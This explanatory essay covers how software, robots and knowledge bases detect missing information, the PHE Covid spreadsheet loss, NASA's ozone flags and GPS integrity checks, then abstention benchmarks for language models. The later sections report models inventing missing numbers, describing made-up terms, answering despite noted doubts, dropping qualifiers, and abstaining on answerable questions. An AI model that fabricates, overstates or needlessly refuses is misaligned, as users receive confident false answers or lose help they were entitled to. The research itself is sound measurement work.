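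Suppose the softbot has to back up every file in a folder. Under the open-world assumption, there may always be another file that it hasn't seen, so it can never conclude that it has finished. It also can't tell when listing the folder again would be pointless. XII solves both problems with *local closed-world information*, a record that the program's information about one limited subject is complete. After listing the folder, XII records that the list is complete. It then concludes that any file not on the list is not in the folder, while still assuming that other folders may contain files it hasn't seen.

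The same method works for identifying people. If a user wants to send something to "Mitchell at CMU", the softbot can't assume that the one Mitchell it has on record is the only one at the university. It runs a command that lists every Mitchell at CMU, asks the user to choose if necessary, and records that the list is complete. In experiments, such records substantially improved the softbot's performance by removing redundant searches.

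Completeness records can also go out of date. If someone adds a file to the folder, the record that the softbot knows all the files in it becomes false, although every individual fact in the softbot's memory is still true. *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) therefore gave the softbot a fast method for revising its completeness records as well as its facts. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) later gave a more general method, with robots in mind. But a program can revise a record only if it detects the change, and the softbot may not detect a file that another user adds.

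### Measuring completeness in Wikidata

Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers maintain, has over 100 million items, too many for anyone to check one by one. Razniewski and colleagues define its completeness by comparing it with an imaginary knowledge base that contains every true statement on a subject. *Recall* is the share of those statements that the real knowledge base contains, and it is complete on the subject if its recall is 100%. In their example, a knowledge base records that Marie Curie was a citizen of Poland but not that she was a citizen of Russia and France, so its recall for her citizenships is one in three.

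For some subjects there is no ideal store to compare with. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count as hobbies. A program's list of his hobbies can't be complete or incomplete until somebody decides what a hobby is. Completeness is much easier to define for countries in the United Nations or mountains over 1,000 metres in a given country.

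Where nobody has recorded a completeness statement, researchers look for other evidence:

- **Counts in text.** A web page may report that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. If the store lists 200, its recall is about 92%. If it lists 218, a program that adds facts automatically should reject further candidates, at least until the next prize.
- **Growth.** A list that has almost stopped growing may be nearly complete, though its editors may also have lost interest.
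- **Overlap.** Researchers can apply capture–recapture to two stores, or to two samples, as they would to two address books.
- **Typical properties.** Most winners of the prize have a degree, so if an entry for a winner names no university, something is probably missing from it.

Unlike a count or an overlap, typical properties show which entry may be missing a fact and what kind of fact it is, so they can turn an unknown gap into a suspected one. But they only work for existing entries, because a winner without an entry has no list of properties to examine.

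Curators can also record important negative facts, for example that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize. A program can then answer "no" about Hawking without assuming that its list of winners is complete. Negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so it is practical to record only the few that people are likely to ask about.

Completeness matters when programs build knowledge bases as well as when people consult them. In their survey, Razniewski and colleagues report that even the best programs for extracting facts from text found only 75% of the facts in a popular test. They also discuss language models, but found that research on completeness had so far made little use of them.

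### "If it were true, I would know"

Most people have never seen a list of South America's oil producers, but they may still feel able to say that a particular country isn't one. The psychologist Allan Collins studied this kind of reasoning in the 1970s and built it into SCHOLAR, a program by Jaime Carbonell that taught South American geography through dialogue. Early versions used a form of negation as failure. Carbonell and Collins (1974) report that these versions answered "No" when asked whether oil was a product of Brazil, only because nobody had listed oil as a product in the program's entry for Brazil.

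Later versions needed a reason to give this answer. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) thought that complete sets are rare, so a program should mark them. SCHOLAR marked its list of Argentina's northern neighbours, Paraguay and Bolivia, as complete, so it could say that Uruguay wasn't one. Its list of cities in Chile had no such mark. To deny that São Paulo is in Chile, it used the fact that São Paulo is in Brazil and assumed that the city has only one location. People can be misled by the same assumption. Somebody in one of Collins's dialogues said that Philadelphia is not in New Jersey because it is in Pennsylvania, but there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there could well be one in New Jersey.

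When SCHOLAR found no contradiction, it tried what Collins called a *lack-of-knowledge inference*. Each fact in its memory had a tag for its importance. Asked whether Uruguay produces oil, it would proceed as follows:

1. It looks for similar countries that have oil among their products, and finds Venezuela.
2. It checks how important oil is for Venezuela.
3. It checks whether it has stored facts about Uruguay that are less important than that.
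4. If it has, it would probably also have a record of Uruguay's oil if there were any, so it answers "probably not".

When asked whether Uruguay produces sand, SCHOLAR finds no similar country with sand among its products. It therefore has no basis for judging whether its data would include sand if Uruguay produced it, and answers that it doesn't know whether any South American country produces sand.

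The inference assumes that a program knows similar amounts about similar things. If the person who entered the data wrote at length about Uruguay's climate but skipped its minerals, SCHOLAR's detailed knowledge of the country would mislead it. Collins and colleagues tried to limit this risk by comparing knowledge on the same topic, such as agricultural products. The inference also fails for minor facts. In one of the dialogues, a person was asked where else in South America there was oil and said that Venezuela was the only country making money from it. Other countries were also making money from oil, but less.

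People are sensitive to some of these conditions. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked 14 students to rate how likely it was that somebody had had a particular experience, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). The average rating was 1.26, and it fell to −0.78 when the students also learned that the person could not remember the experience. That average was −1.46 if the person was an expert on the subject but only −0.10 if the person was a novice. The students also treated failing to remember as stronger evidence against the experience when it was memorable, such as seeing an elephant at the zoo rather than a lynx.

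Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge their own expertise by noticing how many similar facts they can recall, which is close to SCHOLAR's method, but a second experiment ruled this out. SCHOLAR may have reached conclusions similar to people's, but it probably did so in a different way.

Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, made the assumption explicit. Their program EPILOG assumes that it knows every major body part of any creature it is familiar with. It is familiar with pigs, wings are a major body part, and it does not know that pigs have any, so it concludes that they have none. It can't apply this reasoning to an unfamiliar insect or to a pig's appendix, which is not a major body part.

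EPILOG checks what it knows with a quick search that allows very little inference, so it avoids an endless search for a proof. But this check can go wrong when EPILOG proves "if p, then q" in a common way, by assuming p and deriving q. If it assumes that pigs have wings and then checks whether it knows this, it finds the assumption in memory and wrongly reports that it does. It must instead start from not knowing that pigs have wings and conclude that they don't. EPILOG reports this conclusion as "NO with probability 1", which is too confident, and Morbini and Schubert acknowledge that the premises behind such conclusions hold only approximately.

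### Robots that plan to find out

A robot can look for missing information itself. *Self-Understanding & Self-Extension*, by Wyatt, Aydemir and colleagues, describes two robots from 2010, Dora and George, that represent gaps in their knowledge and plan how to fill them.

The robot Dora maps an office building as a network of places. Where it detects unexplored space, it adds a *placeholder*, a hypothesized place that it hasn't visited. It also marks each room whose type it hasn't identified. To investigate a placeholder, Dora drives there and scans the area with a laser. To find out what a room is for, it looks for objects, since milk cartons and cups suggest a kitchen, while bookshelves and journals suggest an office. A separate part of the system decides which gap to work on first.

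The robot George learns the colours and shapes of objects on a table by talking to a person. If an object's colour is unlike any George has learned, George asks what colour it is. If George can't decide between colours it has already learned, it names the most likely one and asks whether that is right. Its question depends on what kind of information is missing, which goes further than asking for help whenever it is unsure.

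George can therefore detect that it lacks a word for a colour, a mild form of unawareness, and get the word from its tutor, because its designers had already programmed it to represent objects as having colours. Dora has a fixed list of room types and cannot represent a new one, so in a server room it could only be uncertain about which type on its list applied. Dora's placeholders depend on what its sensors detect, so if the laser registers a closed door as part of the wall, the map will show no gap there.

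All these designs depend on somebody to vouch that certain information is complete. The shop's manager vouches for the March payments, the softbot's programmers for the command that lists every Mitchell, and SCHOLAR's editors for the list of Argentina's neighbours. A program can sometimes catch a false claim of completeness, for instance when a second source includes a Mitchell missing from the list. But checking every claim this way would require a complete second source, and somebody would have to vouch for that too. A false claim that nothing contradicts does more harm than no claim, because the program will answer "no" where it would otherwise have answered "unknown". If a clerk forgets to enter a payment for a March order, the manager's statement stays in the database, and the program will use it to wrongly conclude that the order is unpaid.

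## What systems in service have noticed and missed

In autumn 2020, 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests in England dropped out of the national case counts for up to a week, but the published figures still looked normal. Other systems have done better at detecting problems in their data. The software of an ozone-measuring satellite flagged its most unusual readings, and aircraft navigation receivers can detect when a satellite is sending a faulty signal.

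### Covid-19 cases lost in a file transfer

Laboratories sent their results to Public Health England (PHE), a government health agency, as CSV files (plain lists of values separated by commas). According to BBC News' *Excel* (2020), an automatic process at PHE pulled these lists into Excel templates for upload to a central system. That system provided data for the daily case figures and for NHS Test and Trace, which phoned infected people, asked whom they had met, and told those contacts to isolate.

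PHE's developers had chosen an old spreadsheet format, XLS, which holds at most 65,536 rows. Techdirt's *16K COVID-19 Cases Go Missing In UK* (2020) quotes a BBC passage explaining that each test result took up several rows, so a template could hold far fewer than 65,536 results. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the Guardian's explanation that the bottom rows disappear when somebody opens a longer CSV file in Excel, and the new tests were at the bottom.

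Baroness Harding, the interim head of the National Institute for Health Protection, gave a different explanation in a letter of 12 October 2020, published by UK Parliament. She denied that the old format was the cause and wrote that testing had increased so much that some Excel files exceeded a size threshold and did not upload. If she was right, somebody could have noticed the missing files by counting, whereas in the press version each file arrived looking complete. Prime Minister Boris Johnson's description of the data as "truncated", reported in a BBC story archived by News Sniffer, fits the press version better. In both versions, the data exceeded a limit and nothing in the process raised an alarm.

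The missing cases should have appeared in the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October, with 11,968 of them in the last three days, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). By the end of that week, the true figure was nearer 11,000 cases a day than the roughly 7,000 the government reported. But 7,000 was believable, and the regional pattern looked right too. Health Secretary Matt Hancock told Parliament that the missing cases were spread essentially evenly (Hansard, the official record of debates, 2020). Comparing regions can't reveal a loss of the same proportion everywhere, though it can reveal a loss in one region.

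Every patient received their result as usual, with advice to isolate. The tracers did not know about these cases, so they did not alert the patients' contacts. The government's scientific advisers had warned that a total delay of more than 48 to 72 hours before contacts isolate has a significant effect on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Clark (2020), the chair of a parliamentary committee, quoted that advice when writing to Harding. PHE passed the outstanding cases to the tracers by 1am on 3 October, by which time 3,873 of them were more than 72 hours late.

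The tracers had contacted 51% of the cases by 9am on 5 October, according to Hansard's *Covid-19 Update* (2020), and 79% a week later. Harding (2020) later reported that they had notified 76% of the contacts these people named. Pulse's *Nearly 50k Covid contacts untraced amid PHE 'technical issue'* reported an estimate by the opposition Labour Party that up to 48,000 contacts may have gone untraced in the week of the fault.

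PHE found the fault overnight on 2 October, in the process that loaded results into its dashboards. Neither its statement nor Harding's letter explains what alerted the staff. Harding wrote that the service already had several automated and manual checks, but the losses had continued for a week despite them. PHE could have caught the losses by comparing the number of people who had been told they were positive with the number of cases in its central system, because the fault did not affect how patients received their results. The immediate repair was to split large files into smaller ones, which removes this cause of missing cases but would not detect cases that went missing for another reason.

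### Ozone readings that the software doubted

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, and people wondered why NASA had not reported the fall first. A story soon spread that NASA's computers had discarded the low readings as errors, and that its scientists found them only after the British paper appeared. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, repeats the claim that the computer ignored low readings.

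The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard the story used to argue against robust statistical methods, which limit the influence of extreme values, and he asked NASA about it. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes the reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team. McPeters traced the story to a television interview with a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing ozone data at the time. He wrote that the software never simply discarded data. The satellite's ozone mapper made 50 million measurements a year, some inevitably bad, and the software flagged suspicious ones. One rule flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. Nobody had reliably measured ozone levels that low before 1983.

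McPeters and his colleague Pawan Bhartia gave a fuller account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). Together with Farman's recollections, it gives this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | The satellite measures less than 180 units over Antarctica |
| June–July 1984 | NASA processes these data and notices a sudden increase in flags |
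| October 1984 | New readings from a station at the South Pole confirm the satellite's |
| December 1984 | NASA submits a conference abstract, and Farman's group submits its paper |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the British paper |
| August 1985 | NASA presents its map of the ozone hole in Prague |

NASA's scientists therefore knew about the low readings almost a year before the British paper came out. Most of the evidence comes from the scientists' own accounts, written years later about an episode that had embarrassed NASA, and these differ slightly on whether they started work on the data in June, July or August 1984. But the conference abstract supports their accounts, and RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, concluded in 2017 that the scientists had noticed and investigated the flags in 1984.

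The satellite team took several months to believe its readings. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the team first suspected an instrumental effect. The satellite was well past its design life of one year, although its readings outside the polar region were normal. Ground measurements were the obvious check, but the South Pole station was reporting about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had taken them at the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew them.

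Halley Bay's readings would have supported the satellite data, but they were not in the shared archive. Farman told Norton (*Joseph Farman*, 1999) that his group saw little point in sending out raw readings it expected to revise. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data confirmed the low values, but his letter went to a group that worked with balloons. NASA had not yet processed that month's satellite data anyway.

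Farman also doubted his own instrument. He came to trust the decline after checking the records of tests with standard lamps, and because the instrument still gave reasonable values at other times of year. He remained critical of NASA, saying in an oral-history interview excerpted in the comments on RealClimate's article that the software had flagged something like 70% of one October's data and that nobody was told. He agreed that NASA had kept the readings, so his complaint was that people had not looked at the flags. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, unless he was thinking of the months before anyone examined the flags.

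The popular story is partly true, because the flagged readings were not ready to use. The software calculated ozone amounts by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. These profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process a much thinner layer. NASA's scientists had to create new profiles by extrapolating from the lowest ones. Like the robot Dora, whose list of room types had no entry for a new type, the software could detect that something did not fit but had no suitable description for it. Because NASA had kept the data, people could add the description later.

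The team noticed because it had a rough idea of how many flags to expect, and there were far more in October 1983. A single flag would not have meant much, since a few bad readings are normal among 50 million.

### A receiver that checks its satellites

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which shifts all the distances by the same unknown amount. The receiver therefore has four unknowns: three coordinates for its position and one clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation:

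measured distance = true distance to the satellite + effect of the clock error

Aircraft receivers have used *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM, since the mid-1990s. It checks satellite signals against each other without help from the ground. *The Global Positioning System* (National Academies, 1995) gives the number of satellites each task requires, and the reasons follow from the equations. Suppose satellite C is sending a faulty signal and the others are working.

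1. **Four satellites.** Four equations determine four unknowns, so the receiver calculates a position that fits all the measurements exactly. C's error makes the position wrong, but there is no measurement left over to contradict it.
2. **Five satellites.** The receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and calculate five positions, as SatSleuth describes. Without a fault, these would nearly coincide. With C at fault, they disagree. The position calculated without C is right, but each of the five fits its own four satellites exactly, so the receiver cannot tell which one to trust.
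3. **Six satellites.** Leaving out one satellite now leaves a group of five, which the receiver can test for disagreement as in step 2. Of the six possible groups, only the one without C passes. The receiver can drop C and continue with the other five.

The satellites also have to be well spread across the sky. If they are bunched together, ordinary small timing errors greatly change the calculated positions, and a real fault is harder to distinguish from those errors.

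The receiver warns the pilot if its positions disagree by more than a threshold. doc.surf's *Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* explains that designers choose the threshold according to how often they will accept a false alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets larger errors go undetected.

The receiver also warns the pilot when it cannot carry out the check. According to *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*, a manual from the receiver manufacturer Garmin, RAIM notifies the pilot when the satellites provide too little coverage for a particular phase of flight. It can also predict whether there will be enough satellites at the destination. When the warning appears, the position on the screen may be accurate, but the receiver cannot confirm it. The warning identifies a gap in the receiver's information about its own reliability, and PHE's file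 transfer had no equivalent warning.

The acceptable position error depends on what the aircraft is doing. Blanch et al. (2012) report that RAIM can guarantee a horizontal error of no more than one nautical mile almost all the time anywhere in the world, and no more than 0.3 nautical miles somewhat less often. Some landing approaches have stricter requirements. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, by a group of European and American specialists (ARAIM TSG), requires an advanced version of RAIM to warn the pilot of any hazardously misleading information within six seconds.

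RAIM still misses errors too small to cross the threshold, and it can miss errors that grow slowly. SatSleuth gives the example of a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the next position from earlier measurements and then corrects the prediction with new ones. The filter can reject a sudden jump. But if a satellite's error grows gradually, each measurement is close to the prediction, and each correction moves the next prediction a little further from the truth.

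Several faults at once are also a problem, because the rule of five satellites for detection and six for identification assumes that only one is faulty, as *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* points out. If several faulty signals agree on the same wrong position, the consistency check passes. Using more than one country's satellites gives the receiver more signals to compare. In Chicago, for example, each system alone provides about 5 to 10 signals, while all of them together provide 25 to 35. But using more satellites also makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

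### An independent expectation

If a program's store would be the same whether an item had never existed or had been lost on the way in, the program cannot detect the loss by examining the store, because any procedure it runs on the store will give the same result in both cases. To detect the loss, it needs an independent expectation of what the store should contain, based on information that differs between the two cases and that the loss has not affected.

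The expectation has to come from a source independent of the data being checked. If PHE had counted the rows in its spreadsheets after Excel had cut them short, the count would have matched the number in the central system, whereas a count from the laboratories would have differed. The Kalman filter has the same weakness when an error grows slowly, because its predictions come from the measurements they are used to check.

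Numbering the items is another way to create an expectation. If a laboratory numbers its results and the program receives 1, 2, 3 and 5, the program can conclude that it lacks number 4. But if the end of a file is missing, the remaining numbers have no gap. The program would notice only when the next file started at a higher number than expected, or if the laboratory had also sent a total. A gap in the numbering is more useful than a total because it shows which result is missing, not just how many are. A spare satellite is more useful still, because the receiver can calculate the correct position without the faulty signal.

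The expectation can also be wrong. In July 1984, NASA's scientists could see that the satellite and the South Pole station disagreed, but they needed a further measurement to tell which was at fault. A receiver with five satellites is in much the same position. Completeness statements also provide expectations, and they can likewise be false.

Some expectations concern only a quantity. The missing mass gives a program an expected rate of new items without identifying any of them, and the ozone team's idea of a normal number of flags was similar. Such expectations are easy to form, but a loss has to be large or sudden to be noticed. A shortfall of 4,000 did not stand out while daily Covid-19 cases were rising.

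The systems also differed in how much people had to do. The receiver has a built-in expectation, so it detects the disagreement and warns the pilot by itself. The ozone software flagged the readings, but scientists had to interpret the increase in flags. PHE's software neither flagged the loss nor warned anyone, so staff had to discover it themselves.

### Gaps that never enter the record

People wrote about these incidents because somebody eventually noticed a gap or a fault. If PHE's files had exceeded the limit by only a few rows on a single day, the missing cases might never have been noticed. Successful checks are also easy to overlook, because people have little reason to write a report when a receiver drops a faulty satellite and keeps working.

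Case records therefore cannot show what share of gaps systems detect, which kind of check detects the most, or how often systems lose information without anyone noticing. The argument that detection requires an independent expectation doesn't depend on how typical these cases are, but any estimate of how often real systems have such an expectation would. To measure a system's detection rate, somebody has to know in advance what is missing, for example by removing it on purpose.

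## Tests of whether language models say that information is missing

Researchers who test language models usually create the gaps in information themselves, so that they know what is missing. They write questions that the available information does not settle, mix them with ordinary questions, and count how often a model abstains. Abstaining can mean answering "I don't know", requesting the missing detail or pointing out what is wrong with the question. Refusing a dangerous request is a separate matter. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, covers abstention based on human values separately from abstention based on the query or the model.

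### Making gaps on purpose

Some test questions, such as what people born deaf hear when they think, have no answer that anybody could look up. More detail would not help, so a model only has to recognise this kind of question.

Other questions can't be answered only because information has been left out. For example, a question might ask how much medicine to give a dog at a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) produces such questions in bulk from mathematics and science problems that open with some background. It keeps each original and adds a copy with only the final question. If a model solves the original and abstains on the copy, it has responded to the missing background, because nothing else differs.

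Researchers can also ask a model about something that does not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, did this with thousands of invented terms. Another method is to give the model a passage with the answer removed, but this leaves information missing only if the model cannot already answer the question without it. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found that GPT-4o could answer more than half the questions in two popular collections without any passage. They discarded every question it could answer this way, which cut one collection from 7,405 questions to 2,291.

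In all these tests, the information is missing from the question, the passage or what people have recorded about the world. To find gaps in a model's own knowledge, researchers ask factual questions that have answers. Nobody can list beforehand which facts a model lacks, so researchers infer a gap when the model fails to answer correctly.

### Abstention and false abstention

Suppose a test has 50 unanswerable questions and 50 answerable ones, and three programs take it:

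| Program | Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions | Share of abstentions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Abstains at random, 80% of the time | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50% |
| Examines the question | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 89% |

On the unanswerable questions alone, the program that always abstains scores best, and the other two cannot be told apart. The column for answerable questions, which gives the rate of *false abstention*, shows that only one of the three programs detects missing information. Among six widely used small models that Jung and Gonen tested, those that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common, real ones, so part of their good score may come from a general reluctance to answer.

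For factual questions, researchers often report how frequently a model guesses when it does not know the answer. They divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. This figure can also mislead, because it leaves out how much the model knows.

### Early tests and AbstentionBench

Two papers shaped this research. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that a suitably prompted model could estimate the probability that an answer was correct, and that larger models gave more accurate estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Zhangyue Yin and colleagues studied unanswerable questions. Researchers still use their collection of questions, SelfAware.

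Since then, tests have covered many more kinds of missing information. Yin and colleagues identified abstentions using embedding distances, which measure how similar two pieces of text are. Most researchers now have a second language model read each response and judge whether it abstains. Developers also now train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

AbstentionBench brings much of the earlier work together. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 collections of questions, kept 17, and added the three they had made by deleting background. The result has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

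- questions with no agreed answer
- questions that assume something false
- questions about events since the model's training
- questions of opinion
- questions whose background lacks a necessary detail
- questions that leave the user's intention unclear

They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and several sizes of Meta's Llama. The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The models rarely abstained on answerable questions.

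No model did consistently well. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of obviously unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages. Llama's average was almost the same with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as with 405 billion. This is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' findings, because a large model might give accurate probabilities when a prompt asks for them and still answer ordinary questions without using them.

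Greater knowledge did not reliably help either. On mathematics problems with the background information removed, models that solved more of the intact problems also abstained more, but on questions whose answers had changed since training, models with more correct answers abstained less. Nothing in the training text marks the old answers as out of date, so a model does not know that it lacks the current ones unless it takes into account that such facts change.

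The most surprising result concerned training for reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

- **DeepSeek R1 Distill** with Llama 3.3 70B
- **s1.1** with Qwen 2.5 32B

The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where such training normally helps, although s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Qwen. When a problem was missing a number, s1.1 often made one up and used it to solve the problem.

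Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of the model s1.1 at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) and made it answer. With more reasoning, it solved more problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed. The written reasoning also contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers, so a model could mention a problem with the question and then answer anyway.

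A likely cause is the reward used in training. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a version after each stage of training. Its abstention mostly improved while it learned from example responses and human preferences, then got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. If every training problem has a solution, training does little to teach a model that some problems have none. Kirichenko and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, which they could test on only a few models. All the models in their study date from early 2025 or before, so the figures describe an older generation.

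### Invented concepts

Jung and Gonen built their invented terms from parts of real ones. They combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it. For names of events and works, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to an unrelated item such as "Wagner". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and removed any name that appeared in it, which left 62,411 concepts.

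A model that describes one of these concepts is making the description up, so a grader does not need to know any facts. In a later check of a sample, however, web searches suggested that 4.6% of the concepts did exist. Removing them did not change the findings.

The wording of the question made a large difference. "Does the term X actually exist?" leaves the matter open, while "What does X mean?" assumes that it exists. The table gives the share of invented terms for which a model failed to abstain, from tests on a sample of about 1,000:

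| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Larger models were again not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B described made-up terms about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma invented far fewer meanings for medical terms than the general version, but a legal version of Mistral did worse than the original on legal terms.

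The reasoning models in the study also had high rates, in line with AbstentionBench. But GPT-OSS 20B described fewer invented terms at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, where the rate for questions about meaning was 54.8%. So reasoning for longer does not always make abstention worse. Training a model to reason may affect abstention quite differently from having it reason at length on a given question. A made-up word may also be easier to notice on reflection than a missing number.

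The right response to an invented name is less clear. A model that denies that "entermolecule chemistry" exists is reasoning as SCHOLAR did about Uruguay's oil, inferring that something does not exist because it has no record of it. This gives the right answer for an invented name but could give a dangerous one for a rare disease. Jung and Gonen found that models which abstained often on invented concepts also abstained often on real concepts with no more than 15 mentions in the document collection, with a correlation of 0.78, against 0.31 for common concepts. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. The result also suggests that models do not clearly distinguish things that do not exist from things they have rarely seen. If so, "I have no information about this" is a safer reply than "there is no such thing".

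### Questions with some of the answers missing

A model often has enough information to answer only part of a question. In a small pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (November 2026) gave models short reference texts and three-part questions. In one example, a user asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score the university requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The text might cover all three parts, two of them or only one. Mohammadi wrote 30 such cases and ran each five times on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

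Some of the texts make it easy to draw a false conclusion. One states that migrants pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same right to care, but not what the surcharge pays for. A reader might assume from this that healthcare is free for the whole family.

With no instruction about how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a claim about 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B made one about 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the text and to point out any part it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to omit 7% of the answers that the text contained, but Claude Haiku omitted none.

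The models may have noticed the gaps even without the instruction. A model may fill a gap from its general knowledge because it infers that the user wants this, and Mohammadi counted an added claim as unsupported even if it was true. Still, the result shows that models can identify which part of a question a short text leaves unanswered, which is much easier than searching everything they learned in training.

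With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. The text said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, and the model answered that the required score was 6.5. Where the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, the model answered with a plain "no". In each case the model dropped the qualifier ("most" or "many"), so a reader of the answer could not tell that the information was incomplete.

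### Whose information is missing

A model that abstains should also be able to tell whether to ask the user or look something up. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by letting models answer a question, label it as defective, or label it as sound but beyond their ability. The test has more than 3,500 questions. The defective ones include unanswerable questions from SelfAware and mathematics problems with a premise removed. The sound ones include mathematics olympiad problems and questions that normally require a web search, which the models had to attempt without one.

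The label for a model's own ignorance depends on the model. If it answers a sound question correctly, there is nothing to admit, so Ren and colleagues scored this label only on the sound questions that the model failed. The scores are F1 scores, which are high only if a model both finds most of the relevant cases and seldom applies the label to the wrong ones. Ren and colleagues ran 18 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Six of them scored as follows:

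| Model | Knowledge: defective question | Knowledge: own ignorance | Reasoning: defective question | Reasoning: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

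On knowledge questions, models were better at recognising a defective question than at saying they did not know the answer. On the reasoning problems, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training used for such versions leads models to strongly expect every problem to have a solution, so they attribute their failures to the problem.

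The scores are less impressive than they look. Under Ren and colleagues' formula, a program that labelled every question as defective would score 66.7 for defective questions and zero for its own limits. A program that never answered and chose between the two labels at random would score about 50 for each. Several models averaged less than that on questions of knowledge, partly because they guessed instead of abstaining, so a low score does not always mean that a model confused defective questions with its own limits.

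Ren and colleagues also read through the errors and found that confusion in both directions. In one problem, Marissa makes three-quarters as many chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and the task is to find their total over 12 hours, but no actual amount is given for either of them. Models introduced symbols for the unknown amounts and then attributed their failure to work them out to their own limitations. The reverse happened with a question about which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page about dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question is precise, but models that did not have the answer called it vague.

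In an earlier study, *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) found similar confusion in older models. They had models invent tasks that they would and would not be able to do, and later gave them the same tasks to attempt. Even the best model, GPT-4o, repeated its earlier judgement and reason only 80% of the time. In half of the cases where GPT-4o gave two different reasons for being unable to do a task, one reason was missing context and the other was a limit on its own abilities. A program that mistakes missing context for a limit on its abilities will apologise instead of asking for the context.

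Jain and Garimella went further and had models name the missing item. Their method has these steps:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a question and a passage and states what information is missing. It does this five times.
2. The program compares the five statements and picks the one most similar in meaning to the rest.
3. A larger model, GPT-4o, searches the passage for the supposedly missing item. If it finds the item, the program concludes that the passage is sufficient, and otherwise that it is not.

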